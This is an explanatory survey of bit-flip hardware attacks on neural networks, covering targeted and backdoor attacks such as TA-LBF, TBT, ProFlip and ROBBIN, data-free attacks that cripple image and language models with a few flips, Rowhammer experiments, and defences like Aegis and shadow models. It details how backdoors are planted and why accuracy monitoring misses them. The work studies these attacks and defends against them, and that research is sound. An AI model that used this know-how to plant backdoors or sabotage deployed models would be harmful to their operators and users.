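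Whether raising the number of flips needed from 13 to 31 protects the network depends on the hardware. Pranto and colleagues say that attacks such as Rowhammer can usually flip fewer than 10 to 20 bits in secure memory modules. If so, an attacker could break the ordinary ResNet-18 but would fall just short on the defended one. But the 31-flip figure comes from the 2019 search with its original goal. Pranto and colleagues didn't try the version that pushes every image into one class, which needed six flips where the original needed 20 on the undefended 8-bit ResNet-20 in the RA-BNN experiments.

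## Attacks that target chosen inputs or plant a backdoor

An attacker who wants one particular error and otherwise normal behaviour needs flips that change the answer to some inputs and leave the rest alone. The Bit-Flip Attack can't find them, because its progressive bit search looks only for the largest rise in the loss. Targeted and backdoor attacks give the search a different objective. In general form, the attacker solves

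minimise L_error(B̂) + λ × L_normal(B̂), subject to D(B̂, B) ≤ k

where B and B̂ are the weight bits before and after the attack, and D counts the flips. L_error compares the network's answers on the targeted inputs with the answer the attacker wants. L_normal compares its answers on a sample of ordinary inputs with the right ones. A larger λ gives more protection to normal accuracy, and k is the flip budget. The inputs in L_error are unaltered images in a targeted attack, and images with the trigger added in a backdoor attack.

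### One class mistaken for another

In T-BFA, the attack that made a network classify hens as geese, Rakin and colleagues used the same bit-by-bit search with three different objectives. The first is to make the network assign every image to one class. The second is to make it assign the images of one class to another, ignoring all other images. The third, which they call stealthy, adds the L_normal term with λ equal to 1. None of the three has a fixed limit on bit flips. The search stops when the attack succeeds on nearly every image or makes no progress for three rounds.

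On an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 69.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the means of three runs were:

| Objective | Flips | Success rate | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image becomes "goose" | 32.6 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| "Hen" becomes "goose", other images ignored | 16.7 | 100% | 32.1% |
| "Hen" becomes "goose", other images protected | 27.3 | 100% | 59.5% |

Protecting the other images takes about 11 more flips and saves 27 points of accuracy, but the network still loses almost 10 points. One likely reason is that L_normal used only 25 images to represent 999 other classes. The success rate was also measured on just 25 images of hens that the search hadn't used. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 had 91.9% accuracy before the stealthy attack and between 31.3% and 88.3% after it, depending on the pair of classes. Rakin and colleagues use the 88.3% figure when they compare T-BFA with earlier attacks.

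### A single image

The method in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, called TA-LBF, makes the network misclassify one chosen image. It changes only the last-layer weights behind two logits, those of the right class and the wanted class. Let p be a logit after the attack, m the highest logit before the attack among all classes except the right one, and δ a safety margin. Then

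L_error = max(m + δ − p_wanted, 0) + max(p_right − m + δ, 0)

The cat photograph from the single bias attack had logits of 5.0 for "cat", 2.0 for "dog" and 1.5 for "bird", so m is 2.0. With δ = 0.5, the attacker needs "bird" to reach 2.5 and "cat" to fall to 1.5. Two flips could do this in an int8 layer with a scale of 0.01:

| Flip | Weight before | Weight after | Neuron's output, chosen cat | Change in logit | Neuron's output, another cat | Change in logit |
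|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top bit of a "cat" weight | 0.05 | −1.23 | 3.0 | −3.84 | 0.2 | −0.26 |
| Second-highest bit of a "bird" weight | 0.10 | 0.74 | 2.0 | +1.28 | 0.3 | +0.19 |

The chosen photograph now has a "cat" logit of 1.16 and a "bird" logit of 2.78. The logits for the other cat photograph hardly change, because the two neurons respond weakly to it. The single bias attack, by contrast, added 4 to the "bird" logit for every photograph.

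Finding such flips is a yes-or-no problem with 8,192 unknowns for an 8-bit ResNet-18 (two classes × 512 weights × 8 bits). TA-LBF makes it continuous with a geometric fact. A list of n numbers consists entirely of 0s and 1s exactly when

every bᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and Σ(bᵢ − ½)² = n/4

The first condition describes a cube, and the second describes a sphere that touches the cube only at the cube's corners. ADMM, the technique used in fault sneaking, can then handle the two conditions in separate steps.

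TA-LBF succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet images tested, using an average of 7.37 bit flips per image, and lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on other images from 69.50% to 69.41%. T-BFA, adapted to target single images, succeeded 79.3% of the time and needed 24.57 flips. On CIFAR-10, TA-LBF needed fewer flips (5.57) but lowered a ResNet's accuracy more, from 92.16% to 88.20%.

Seven flips may still be too many for Rowhammer. The weights that produce two of the ResNet-18's logits take up 1,024 bytes, which normally lie in one or two pages of memory. With one usable flip per page, the attacker could make only one or two of the seven flips. The TA-LBF experiments assume that the attacker can flip any bit.

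Guarding the last layer alone is not enough to stop T-BFA. All the flips in its stealthy attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks landed in that layer, but when Rakin and colleagues barred their search from it, all three versions of T-BFA still succeeded with fewer than 30 additional flips. TA-LBF, by contrast, searches only the last layer.

### Backdoors

A backdoor attacker designs the trigger as well as the flips, so each can make up for the limits of the other. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, planted a backdoor in a network after its deployment, without access to its training, in three steps:

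1. Rank the neurons that feed the target class's logit by gradient, and keep the highest-ranked ones.
2. Adjust the pixels of a small patch until it drives those neurons to a large output, which they set at 10.
3. Adjust the weights from those neurons until images with the patch go to the target class and images without it keep their right answers. The bits that differ from the original weights are the ones to flip.

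If a neuron outputs 10 when the patch is present and 0.5 otherwise, raising its weight to the target logit by 0.3 adds 3 to that logit for an image with the patch and 0.15 for an image without it.

TBT needed 84 flips to send 92% of triggered CIFAR-10 images to the target class in an 8-bit ResNet-18. Step 3 doesn't limit the number of flips, which depends on how many weights the attacker lets it change. *ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reports that TBT took 413 flips to reach 93.2% with 150 weights. The paper's own attack reached 94% with 12 flips on the same architecture and dataset. The paper describes this as a 34-fold reduction, but it is only sevenfold compared with TBT's 84 flips.

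ProFlip saves flips by picking the most promising set of weights, in any layer, and changing one weight at a time. For weights whose increase would help the attack, it uses the score

score = |gradient| × (largest weight in the layer − current value)

In a layer whose largest weight is 0.50, a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of −2 scores 0.9. A weight of 0.45 with a gradient of −5 scores only 0.25, because it has little room to grow. ProFlip tries a range of values for the chosen weight, keeps the one with the lowest combined loss, and repeats until the backdoor works often enough. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that ProFlip lowered the tested networks' accuracy by about two points.

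| Attack | Goal | 8-bit network and data | Flips | Success rate | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-BFA, stealthy | one class mistaken for another | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 27 | 100% of the class | 9.8 points |
| TA-LBF | one image misclassified | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 7 | 100% of attempts | 0.09 points |
| TBT | backdoor | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84 | 92% of triggered images | at least 0.2 points |
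| ProFlip | backdoor | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 94% of triggered images | about 2 points, on other networks |

Two later attacks reduced the number of intended bit flips to one. In the attack by Dong and colleagues (2023), the attacker takes part in training and releases a network that behaves normally but is one flip away from a malicious version. Testing the released network finds nothing wrong, and the file's hash matches because the file is the original. Few attackers could carry this out, because they must both supply the model and later reach the memory of the machine that runs it.

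OneFlip, presented at USENIX Security 2025, plants a backdoor in an ordinary float32 network by flipping a single bit. Its weakness is that Rowhammer, which it uses to flip that bit, also flips bits the attacker didn't choose.

### Designing the backdoor around the memory chip

*ROBBIN* includes the unwanted flips in the attack's design. The attacker first maps which bits on the victim's memory chip flip reliably, and in which direction. The algorithm then simulates placing a page of weights on a page of that memory, applies every flip that would follow, and runs the damaged network. It keeps the placement if the backdoor works more often and accuracy stays above a set limit.

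The three chips tested came from different manufacturers and differed greatly. For a float32 VGG-16 with 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Chip | Share of pages with flippable bits | OneFlip, success rate | OneFlip, accuracy | ROBBIN, success rate | ROBBIN, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% | above 90% | above 85% |
| B | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% | above 90% | above 85% |
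| C | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% | above 90% | above 85% |

The OneFlip figures come from a competing team's runs, so OneFlip's designers might get better results. The explanation for its losses is still plausible, because a stray flip in the top exponent bit of a float32 weight can ruin a network. ROBBIN achieved a success rate of about 90% with accuracy above 83% on all three chips, across both architectures and both number formats.

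ROBBIN needs many more flips than ProFlip or OneFlip, which are designed for an attacker who can flip any chosen bit. It used 70 to 86 flips on the 8-bit ResNet-20, spread over 13 to 16 pages, or about five per page. The estimate of one usable flip per page applies to an attacker who needs particular bits, so it understates what an attacker can do with whatever flips the chip provides. Like ROBBIN, *BridgeHammer* (2026) builds its backdoor from all the flips on the chosen pages.

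Much of the success rate is due to the trigger. ROBBIN's patch covers 10 × 10 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, and on an intact ResNet-20 it sends 62% of images to the target class in int8 and 49% in float32. On chip B, the flips raised these rates by 33 and 41 percentage points, to 95% and 90%. An attacker who accepted the lower rates wouldn't need to touch the memory. ProFlip also optimises its trigger against the intact network, so the trigger probably makes a similar contribution to its 94%.

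The researchers propose keeping model weights off the vulnerable pages. On chip B, this restored the ResNet-20's accuracy to 91% and reduced the attack's success rate to what the trigger achieves alone. The operator has to map the chip first and can't store weights on those pages, which make up 7% of the memory on chip A and 61% on chip C. Avoiding only the worst pages would leave more memory for weights, but the researchers didn't test that against an attacker who then uses the remaining vulnerable pages.

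### Why accuracy monitoring misses these attacks

Overall accuracy is an average, so an attack on a small enough set of inputs barely changes it. If a network gets every image of one class wrong, its accuracy on a balanced test with 1,000 classes falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A backdoor can leave accuracy unchanged, because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger.

Sampling noise hides small losses as well. To notice a drop of d from a known accuracy a, at roughly two standard errors, an operator needs about

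n = 4a(1 − a) / d²

labelled test images. For TA-LBF's drop of 0.09 points on ImageNet, that is about a million images. For ROBBIN's average drop on the 8-bit ResNet-20, from 90.7% to 85.4%, about 120 are enough. Accuracy monitoring can therefore catch some of these attacks, including T-BFA's loss of almost 10 points, provided that it tests the copy in memory. ROBBIN's flips never reach the stored file, so an auditor who reloads the model before testing it examines a clean copy.

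Testing each class separately would expose T-BFA but not an attack on a single image or a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Face recognition systems are even harder to test because each person is in effect a class. Weight Surgery, the last-layer edit that makes a system fail on chosen people, needs only a few photographs of them. Khan and colleagues report that accuracy on everyone else stays the same, and sometimes rises, when the attacker targets only a few people, but declines as the number of targets grows.

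The two-layer detector avoids this problem by checking each pair of photographs as it arrives, but it still has to keep false alarms rare. At 100,000 comparisons a day, a rate of one in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms. Lowering the rate to one in 10,000 cuts that to about 10, and the detector still catches 92.5% of the affected pairs. At one in 100,000, it catches 88.9%.

### Aegis: many exits, chosen at random

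Training defences built against the Bit-Flip Attack protect unevenly against these attacks. Piecewise clustering raised the mean number of flips TA-LBF needed on ImageNet from 7.37 to 51.11, but the attack still succeeded every time. Binary weights can reduce the number of flips an attack needs. Wang and colleagues found that TBT needed 206 flips on an ordinary network but only 50 on a binary one for a similar success rate. This is probably because changing an 8-bit weight to an arbitrary new value takes about four flips on average, while changing a binary weight takes only one.

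Aegis, a defence by Wang and colleagues, relies on the fact that these attacks target the network's final output. The defender leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches small classifiers, called exits, to the hidden layers, so that an image can be classified before it reaches the damaged layers. For each image, the program picks three to five exits at random and uses the first whose confidence exceeds a threshold, usually 0.90 or 0.95. If none does, it uses the last one picked. Wang and colleagues also train the exits on the outputs of a network with simulated bit flips, so that they learn to correct for damage in earlier layers.

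The random choice is there to stop adaptive attacks. With fixed exits, more than 75% of images left one VGG-16 through the same three exits, and an attacker could concentrate on those. Wang and colleagues tested attackers who know the whole defence except the random draws and who include every exit in their loss function. With 50 flips allowed, the average success rates over eight combinations of network and dataset were:

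| Attack | No defence | Aegis, ordinary attack | Aegis, adaptive attack | Aegis, worst adaptive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 80% | 17% | 41% | 58% |
| TA-LBF | 81% | 10% | 31% | 61% |
| ProFlip | 88% | 22% | 37% | 44% |

Wang and colleagues claim a five- to tenfold reduction in success rates, but against adaptive attacks the average reduction is closer to a factor of two or two and a half. The defense still does much better than fixed exits, against which adaptive TA-LBF succeeded at least 78% of the time in every combination. They also tried an attack confined to the first three hidden layers, which later exits can't avoid. It succeeded in up to 52% of cases but lowered accuracy by 6 to 28 points, enough for ordinary monitoring to detect.

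On a real machine, ten Rowhammer flips gave TBT a success rate of 77.8% on an undefended network and 2.0% on one defended by Aegis. The attacker in that test did not adapt to the defence. Each flip took tens or even hundreds of seconds.

Aegis has modest drawbacks. It lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.0 points, but it also cut the average running time on two small devices by about half because many images exit early. Memory use rose from 58.3 to 65.6 megabytes for a VGG-16 and more than tripled for a small ResNet-32, from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes.

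Random exits also let an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly try again with a new draw each time. If the draws were independent, a 31% chance of success per attempt would become 67% after three attempts. Wang and colleagues tested only image classifiers with quantised weights, so the effect of random exits on float32 networks is unknown. In those networks, one flip can send a huge value through every later exit.

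### NeuroPots: decoy neurons

NeuroPots, a defence from 2023, turns a few neurons into decoys whose weights a gradient-based search is especially likely to target. If the attacker flips those weights, the defender can detect the attack by checking a small set of weights, and can repair them from a clean copy.

This depends on the attacker searching where the decoys are. An attacker who recognises the decoys can exclude them, as Rakin and colleagues excluded the last layer, and accept somewhat more flips. TA-LBF searches only the weights behind two logits, so it wouldn't flip decoys elsewhere. With ROBBIN, the chip largely determines where the flips land. If the decoys made up 1% of the weights and 70 flips fell at random, at least one would hit a decoy about half the time.

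## Attacks that need no data or gradients

The Bit-Flip Attack's search needs sample images and a new gradient for every flip. Two newer attacks largely avoid both requirements. One chooses individual weights by their size and position. The other chooses whole groups of parameters by their number format, so the attacker doesn't have to read the values.

### Ranking weights by size and position

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, describe the first attack, which they call Deep Neural Lesion and first posted in 2025. The attacker can read and overwrite the stored weights but has no data and never runs the network. Each flip reverses the sign of one weight, so w becomes −w, a change of 2w. Entering that change in the curvature formula behind Hessian-aware training, with the gradient close to zero, gives

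rise in loss ≈ ½h(2w)² = 2hw²

If the curvature h is similar across a layer, flipping the signs of the largest weights raises the loss the most. Flipping a weight of 0.8 then raises it 64 times as much as flipping a weight of 0.1. The formula only holds for small changes, and flipping the sign of a large weight is a large change, so the formula gives a reason to rank weights by size but doesn't prove that the ranking is correct.

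The attacker ranks weights by absolute value, with two restrictions. One is to consider only the first ten layers. In a ShuffleNetV2, the largest weights are in late layers. Flipping the largest weight in the whole network reduced its accuracy by 0.13%, while flipping the largest weight in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%.

The second restriction applies to convolutional networks, where the attacker flips the sign of at most one weight in each kernel, because two flips in the same kernel can cancel out. For example, an edge detector with weights of +1 and −1 on two neighbouring pixels outputs 0 on an even patch where both pixels are 0.5. Flipping the first sign makes both weights −1, so the detector outputs −1 even though there is no edge. Flipping both signs gives weights of −1 and +1, so the detector outputs 0 on the even patch and still finds edges, but with the opposite sign.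 In a MobileNetV3, two flips removed 81.3% of the accuracy. A third flip in the same kernel reduced the accuracy loss to 47.0%, while a third flip in a different kernel raised it to 94.0%.

A one-pass variant runs the network once on random noise, adds up its outputs and computes the gradient g of that sum for each weight. The ranking then uses

score = |w| + |gw + ½g²w²|

where g² stands in for the curvature, which is expensive to compute. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.5 + |1 + 0.5| = 2.0, ahead of a weight of 0.8 with a gradient of 0.1, which scores 0.88. So this variant does use a gradient, but only one, and it needs no real images.

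### Results on 60 classifiers and other models

Galil and colleagues tested 60 image classifiers. Of these, 48 were trained on ImageNet and 12 on smaller datasets of textures, aircraft, food and cars. They report relative losses, like the RAD of Hong and colleagues, so a loss of 99.8% leaves a ResNet-50 with less than 0.2% accuracy. The 2025 preprint by Galil and colleagues lists the results for each ImageNet network, including these:

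| Network | No pass, 2 flips | No pass, 10 flips | One pass, 2 flips | One pass, 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.5% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.6% | 51.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 7.7% | 90.7% | 1.4% | 12.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.1% | 32.4% | 9.1% | 32.4% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.5% | 25.0% | 2.5% | 27.0% |

By these lists, 42 of the 48 networks lost more than 60% of their accuracy after ten sign flips, whichever variant the attacker used, though the paper's text gives 43. The attack did this with little more than sorting a list. A sign flip is harmless for most weights, and on many of the 48 networks even 100,000 random flips had no consistent effect.

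The abstract reports a loss of 99.8% on ResNet-50 from two flips, which the one-pass variant achieved. For the variant without the pass, the paper reports two different losses on that network after eight flips, 99.7% in a comparison with other attacks and 40.8% in the per-model list, and doesn't explain the difference. The pass doesn't always improve the attack, for example on EfficientNetV2-S.

The researchers consider sign flips usually more destructive than exponent flips in image networks, but in their own comparison, sign flips did more damage on only six of eleven networks after ten flips. The ranking may also put exponent flips at a disadvantage because it picks the largest weights. For any weight of 2 or more, the top exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the weight almost to zero.

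The attack also works on networks that locate objects in a picture and on a language model. One sign flip in the shared early part of a Mask R-CNN lowered its average precision, a score between 0 and 1 for finding and labelling objects, from 0.38 to 0.01. In one example, the damaged network still outlined a dog correctly but mislabelled it. Two flips lowered the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 50 mathematics questions from 78% to 0%.

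For the text classifiers BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, Galil and colleagues report average losses of 70% to 83% over budgets of 10 to 100 flips. These figures are hard to interpret because each task has only two possible answers. On a balanced test, a network that has lost all useful information is still right about half the time, which is a relative loss of around 45%. A network with a loss of 80% is wrong far more often than chance, and Galil and colleagues don't explain how that happens.

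It is also unclear whether the attack works on 8-bit weights. The main text says the comparison with other attacks used int8 networks, but an appendix lists the same figures as results for full-precision networks. In the usual int8 format, flipping the top bit shifts any weight by 128 steps instead of negating it, so large weights are no better as targets than small ones in the same layer.

### Protecting selected sign bits

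If only a few sign bits are dangerous, a defender can use the attacker's ranking to find them and guard only those, either with an error-correcting code or by keeping extra copies and taking a majority vote. Galil and colleagues tested this against the Bit-Flip Attack with up to ten flips:

| Network | Loss with no defence | 0.001% of weights protected | 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
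| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

The paper's claim that protecting 1% nullifies the attack on every model is wrong for MobileNetV2, though very nearly true for the other three. The gradient search and the simple ranking evidently pick many of the same weights, or ones that matter about as much.

The defence needs little memory. In ResNet-50, 1% of the weights is 250,000 weights. Two extra copies of their sign bits take about 63 kilobytes and a list of their positions takes about a megabyte, while the network itself takes 100 megabytes in float32.

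In a second test, the researchers flipped 100,000 random sign bits in each of the 16 networks most vulnerable to such flips. Protecting the top-ranked 1% of weights greatly reduced the damage, while protecting a random 20% hardly helped. Neither test included an attacker who knew about the defence. Such an attacker could compute the same ranking and start with the highest-ranked unprotected weight, or flip the protected weights' exponent bits, which the defence leaves exposed.

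Galil and colleagues also tested the attack against existing defences. One of these stores every weight multiplied by a constant c and divides by c before use, which shrinks errors that add a fixed amount. It doesn't help against a sign flip, because −cw divided by c is still −w. Ten flips also removed 96.5% of a binary ResNet-18's accuracy. They say they built that network with the RA-BNN recipe, but RA-BNN's designers reported that their own ImageNet ResNet-18 still had 37.1% accuracy after 5,000 flips. All the weights in a fully binary layer are the same size, so ranking them by size can't single any out. The flips may have landed in a layer that this version kept at higher precision, but the paper doesn't give the details needed to check.

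### The values that quantisation leaves out

Abumandour and three colleagues showed in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that a quantised model can be attacked through the few values it still stores at high precision. Their attack, CoarseHammer, targets those values and leaves the 8-bit weights alone. The belief that quantised models are harder to attack overlooks them.

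Image networks keep their biases this way because of how integer arithmetic works. The machine multiplies int8 weights by int8 inputs and adds up the products in a 32-bit integer, since the sum would overflow anything much smaller. One step of that integer is worth

s = weight scale × input scale

and the bias is an int32 number with the same step, so the machine can add it directly. The extra precision costs little because a network has few biases, and it avoids a rounding error that would shift every output of a channel. Language models make a similar exception for the weights of their normalisation layers. The official files for two of them, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, store these in float32.

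A flip in bit k of an int32 bias changes its value by s × 2ᵏ, up or down. With a weight scale of 0.01 and an input scale of 0.02, s is 0.0002:

| Bit flipped | Change in the bias |
|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 3.3 |
| 15 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 210 |
| 30 | 215,000 |

Suppose the layer's int8 outputs can represent values from −2.56 to 2.54. A shift of 5.1 or more pushes any value in that range to one of its limits, so flipping any of the bias's top 17 bits (15 to 31) fixes the whole channel at a limit. The attacker doesn't need to target a particular bit. The network also adds the bias at every position of every image, whereas the effect of a damaged weight depends on the input it multiplies.

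Liu and colleagues showed in 2017 that one bias can control a network's answer. Later work on bit flips mostly ignored biases as too small a target for Rowhammer. According to the CoarseHammer paper, the weight reconstruction defence explicitly makes the same assumption.

The researchers measured this difference by flipping one random bit at a time in each tensor, or group of parameters, of six image and audio networks and recording the average squared change in the logits over 200 trials. This average was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the median bias tensor as for the median int8 tensor. Because the changes are squared, the logits themselves moved roughly 8 to 110 times as far. In a ResNet-18, the median drop in accuracy was 75 percentage points for a flip in a high-precision tensor and zero for a flip in an int8 tensor.

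Random tests missed this because the int8 tensors hold 90.3% to 99.8% of these networks' parameter bits. After 64 flips spread over all the bits, the median accuracy of five of the six networks had hardly changed. The exception was DS-CNN, which recognises spoken commands. It keeps 9.7% of its bits in int32, so about six of the 64 flips land there on average, and its accuracy fell to chance in 33.4% of runs. Quantisation therefore protects a network only against flips spread evenly over all its bits. Hong and colleagues found no vulnerable parameters in an 8-bit LeNet5, but that result doesn't carry over to models that keep some parameters at higher precision.

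### How often CoarseHammer succeeds

The attacker needs to know the model's architecture, which shows where the high-precision tensors are and how large they are, but not its weights. The researchers first assumed ideal placement, meaning that every bit they chose at random from those tensors did flip. They tested ten models:

- ResNet-8, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10
- MobileNetV1, which detects whether a photograph contains a person
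- DS-CNN
- the language models Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-4-Mini, on multiple-choice questions with four options

A run succeeded if the model's accuracy fell to what it would get by always giving the most common answer. At least 89.8% of runs on each of the first six models succeeded within 32 flips, and at least 81.5% of runs on each language model succeeded within 64. Among successful runs, the median number of flips was at most 14 for the first six models and at most 24 for the language models.

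Storing the weights in fewer bits doesn't help, because the biases stay in int32. With 4-bit or 6-bit weights, the attack succeeded in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs on two ResNets and in 96% on Llama-3.2-3B.

Retraining the victim doesn't help much either. The researchers fine-tuned the six smaller networks for 50 passes over their data while flipping up to four bits at the start of each pass. Fine-tuning changed up to 40.1% of the int8 weights, which would make a list of bits from an earlier gradient search out of date. Four of the networks still fell to chance accuracy in every run, after a median of at most 18 flips. ResNet-18 did so in only 92% of runs and ResNet-50 in 44%, because training repaired some of the damage between flips. An attacker can therefore keep attacking a model whose weights keep changing. These results don't establish whether the damage from a single early attack would last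 through 50 passes, but the recovery of the two ResNets suggests that it sometimes wouldn't.

### One exact bit or any bit of a tensor

Ideal placement flatters any attack. On a real machine, the attacker first looks for memory cells that flip and can then only use a bit that ends up in one of them. Suppose the attacker has examined m pages of memory, in which each bit is flippable with probability p, and needs r exact bits in r different pages. Each bit gets an equal share of the pages, and all of them must work:

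P(exact) = (1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r

If any of L target bits will do, and they lie in C pages, then

P(any) = 1 − (1 − p)^(mL/C)

The researchers chose a hard case for the attacker, with one gigabyte of memory (262,144 pages) and 0.01 flippable bits per million. The probability that the attacker can flip one exact bit is 262,144 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.0026. The probability is under two in a million for two exact bits, such as the pair that ruins a ResNet-50 in the sign-bit attack. If any bit of the target tensors will do, the probability is between 0.948 and 1.000, depending on the network. The 0.948 figure corresponds to about 1,130 target bits per page, or only about 35 biases.

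Real memory is usually much more vulnerable than the hard case, which has one flippable bit in about 3,000 pages. In a test of 40 modules that the paper cites, the least vulnerable module had 0.11 flippable bits per million and the median had 33. The median is about one per page, which matches the rule of thumb for Rowhammer.

Landing one flip doesn't guarantee success. In simulations of the hard case, CoarseHammer reduced the networks to chance in up to 84% of runs. Three other attacks never did: the Bit-Flip Attack, its adaptation to Rowhammer (DeepHammer), and an attack that needs only part of the weights. By a milder standard, which counted any relative loss of 10% as a success, DeepHammer beat CoarseHammer in four of 24 combinations of network and memory.

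### The test on a real machine

The researchers also ran the whole attack on a desktop computer with up-to-date software and memory that has built-in protection against Rowhammer. The attacker's program had no special privileges and no access to the model file. With 16 pages of flippable memory, the results for nine of the ten models were:

| Model | Flips landed (mean) | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after | Chance |
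|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 2.7 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.7 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | 3.9 | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% |
| DS-CNN | 2.8 | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.9 | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.2 | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.3 | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 67.0 | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25% |

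The language models received far more flips because their normalisation weights fill whole pages, so nearly every flip on those pages hits a target. Stray flips could also crash the victim's program, but did so in fewer than 3% of runs on the image and audio networks and never on the language models.

The attack works only if the high-precision values are in main memory, because Rowhammer can't reach a chip's internal memory. All of this evidence comes from a single preprint, and no other group appears to have repeated the experiments.

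### Range restriction and shadow models

The researchers tested two defences. The first was range restriction, the per-layer cap on outputs that removes most of the vulnerable parameters in float32 networks. It did not change CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six smaller networks. An int8 layer already clips its outputs to a fixed range, and the defence chose the same limits in 91% of the layers. A damaged bias holds its channel at the limit, which is a permitted value, so the defence has nothing to correct. Setting separate, tighter limits for every channel lowered the success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the rate stayed at 96.8% or more on the other five networks.

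The second was a shadow model, a smaller network that checks the main one. A design called DeepDyve reruns the main network whenever the two disagree. This works for a passing computation error, which probably won't recur, but a flipped bias is still there on the second run. The researchers used a checker half the size of the main network and flipped 20 bits in each. The defence then flagged over 96% of inputs, up from 9% before the attack, but couldn't restore the right answers.

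The shadow model did work as an alarm, though. Any operator would notice a jump from 9% to 96%, and reloading the model from a clean file would undo the damage until the next attack.

A more direct defence would guard the high-precision values themselves, though the paper reports no test of this. Defences that guard the top bits of int8 weights, or plant decoys among them, don't cover these values, but there are few enough to copy in full. In the language models, they make up less than 0.04% of the parameter bits, or at most about 1.3 megabytes for Llama-3.2-3B. If the defender kept three copies in separate parts of memory and took a majority vote on each bit, an attacker would have to flip the same bit in two copies. The attacker would then need to target exact bits, which CoarseHammer was designed to avoid.

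## Weight attacks carried out on real hardware

Researchers make most of the bit flips in this literature with a program that overwrites numbers in its own copy of a network. Such a program can flip any bit, whereas in a working machine the memory chip limits which bits an attacker can flip. Hong and colleagues (2019) took those limits from a database of real chips but still made the flips in software. CoarseHammer's desktop test used real memory throughout. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) was the first to break quantised networks that way.

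### What the memory allows

Rowhammer works only on unusually leaky memory cells, which stay in the same places for the life of the chip. Each one usually flips in a single direction, for example from 1 to 0, because it can lose charge but not gain it. Yao and colleagues found that restarting the machine could reverse the direction but didn't change the positions.

The bit the attacker wants to flip also has to lie on a weak cell. Memory holds the model in pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits, and a bit keeps its position within its page wherever the machine puts the page. To flip the 20,000th bit of a page of weights, the attacker needs a physical page whose 20,000th cell is weak and flips in the right direction. The 4-gigabyte module that Yao and colleagues used had about 600,000 weak cells spread over about a million pages. On average, about 18 pages (600,000 ÷ 32,768) have a weak cell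 at any given position, and about nine of those are usable if half of the weak cells flip in the needed direction.

Flipping two specific bits in the same page is far harder than flipping one. If weak cells are distributed independently, fewer than one in 10,000 pairs of bit positions has a page where both bits can be flipped.

Unwanted flips are a further problem for the attacker. Over 60% of the pages with a weak cell had at least two such cells. Yao and colleagues found that these extra flips reduced the damage. This is probably because the search picks bits that reinforce one another, and a stray flip disrupts the combination.

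### DeepHammer

DeepHammer ranks bits by gradient, like the Bit-Flip Attack, but discards any bit without a matching physical page. It favours bits with many matching pages and flips at most one bit per page. Yao and colleagues ran this search on 12 combinations of 8-bit network and dataset, including these:

| Network and data | Weights | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
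| LeNet, clothing images | 0.65 million | 3 | 90.2% | 10.0% |
| VGG-11, spoken commands | 132 million | 5 | 96.4% | 3.4% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 132 million | 3 | 89.4% | 10.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 138 million | 13 | 93.2% | 10.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 million | 21 | 90.7% | 10.9% |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 2.1 million | 2 | 72.0% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 11 million | 24 | 69.5% | 0.2% |
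| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23 million | 23 | 75.6% | 0.2% |

The Bit-Flip Attack needed 13 flips against an 8-bit ResNet-18 when it could choose any bit. The memory's limits on which bits can be flipped nearly doubled that number, but they didn't protect the network, because many combinations of flips are damaging and the search needs only one that the chip can produce.

The spoken-command network's accuracy ended up well below the 8.3% expected from random guessing among 12 commands. DeepHammer pushes nearly all inputs into one class, so the remaining accuracy is roughly that class's share of the test set, which was presumably small here.

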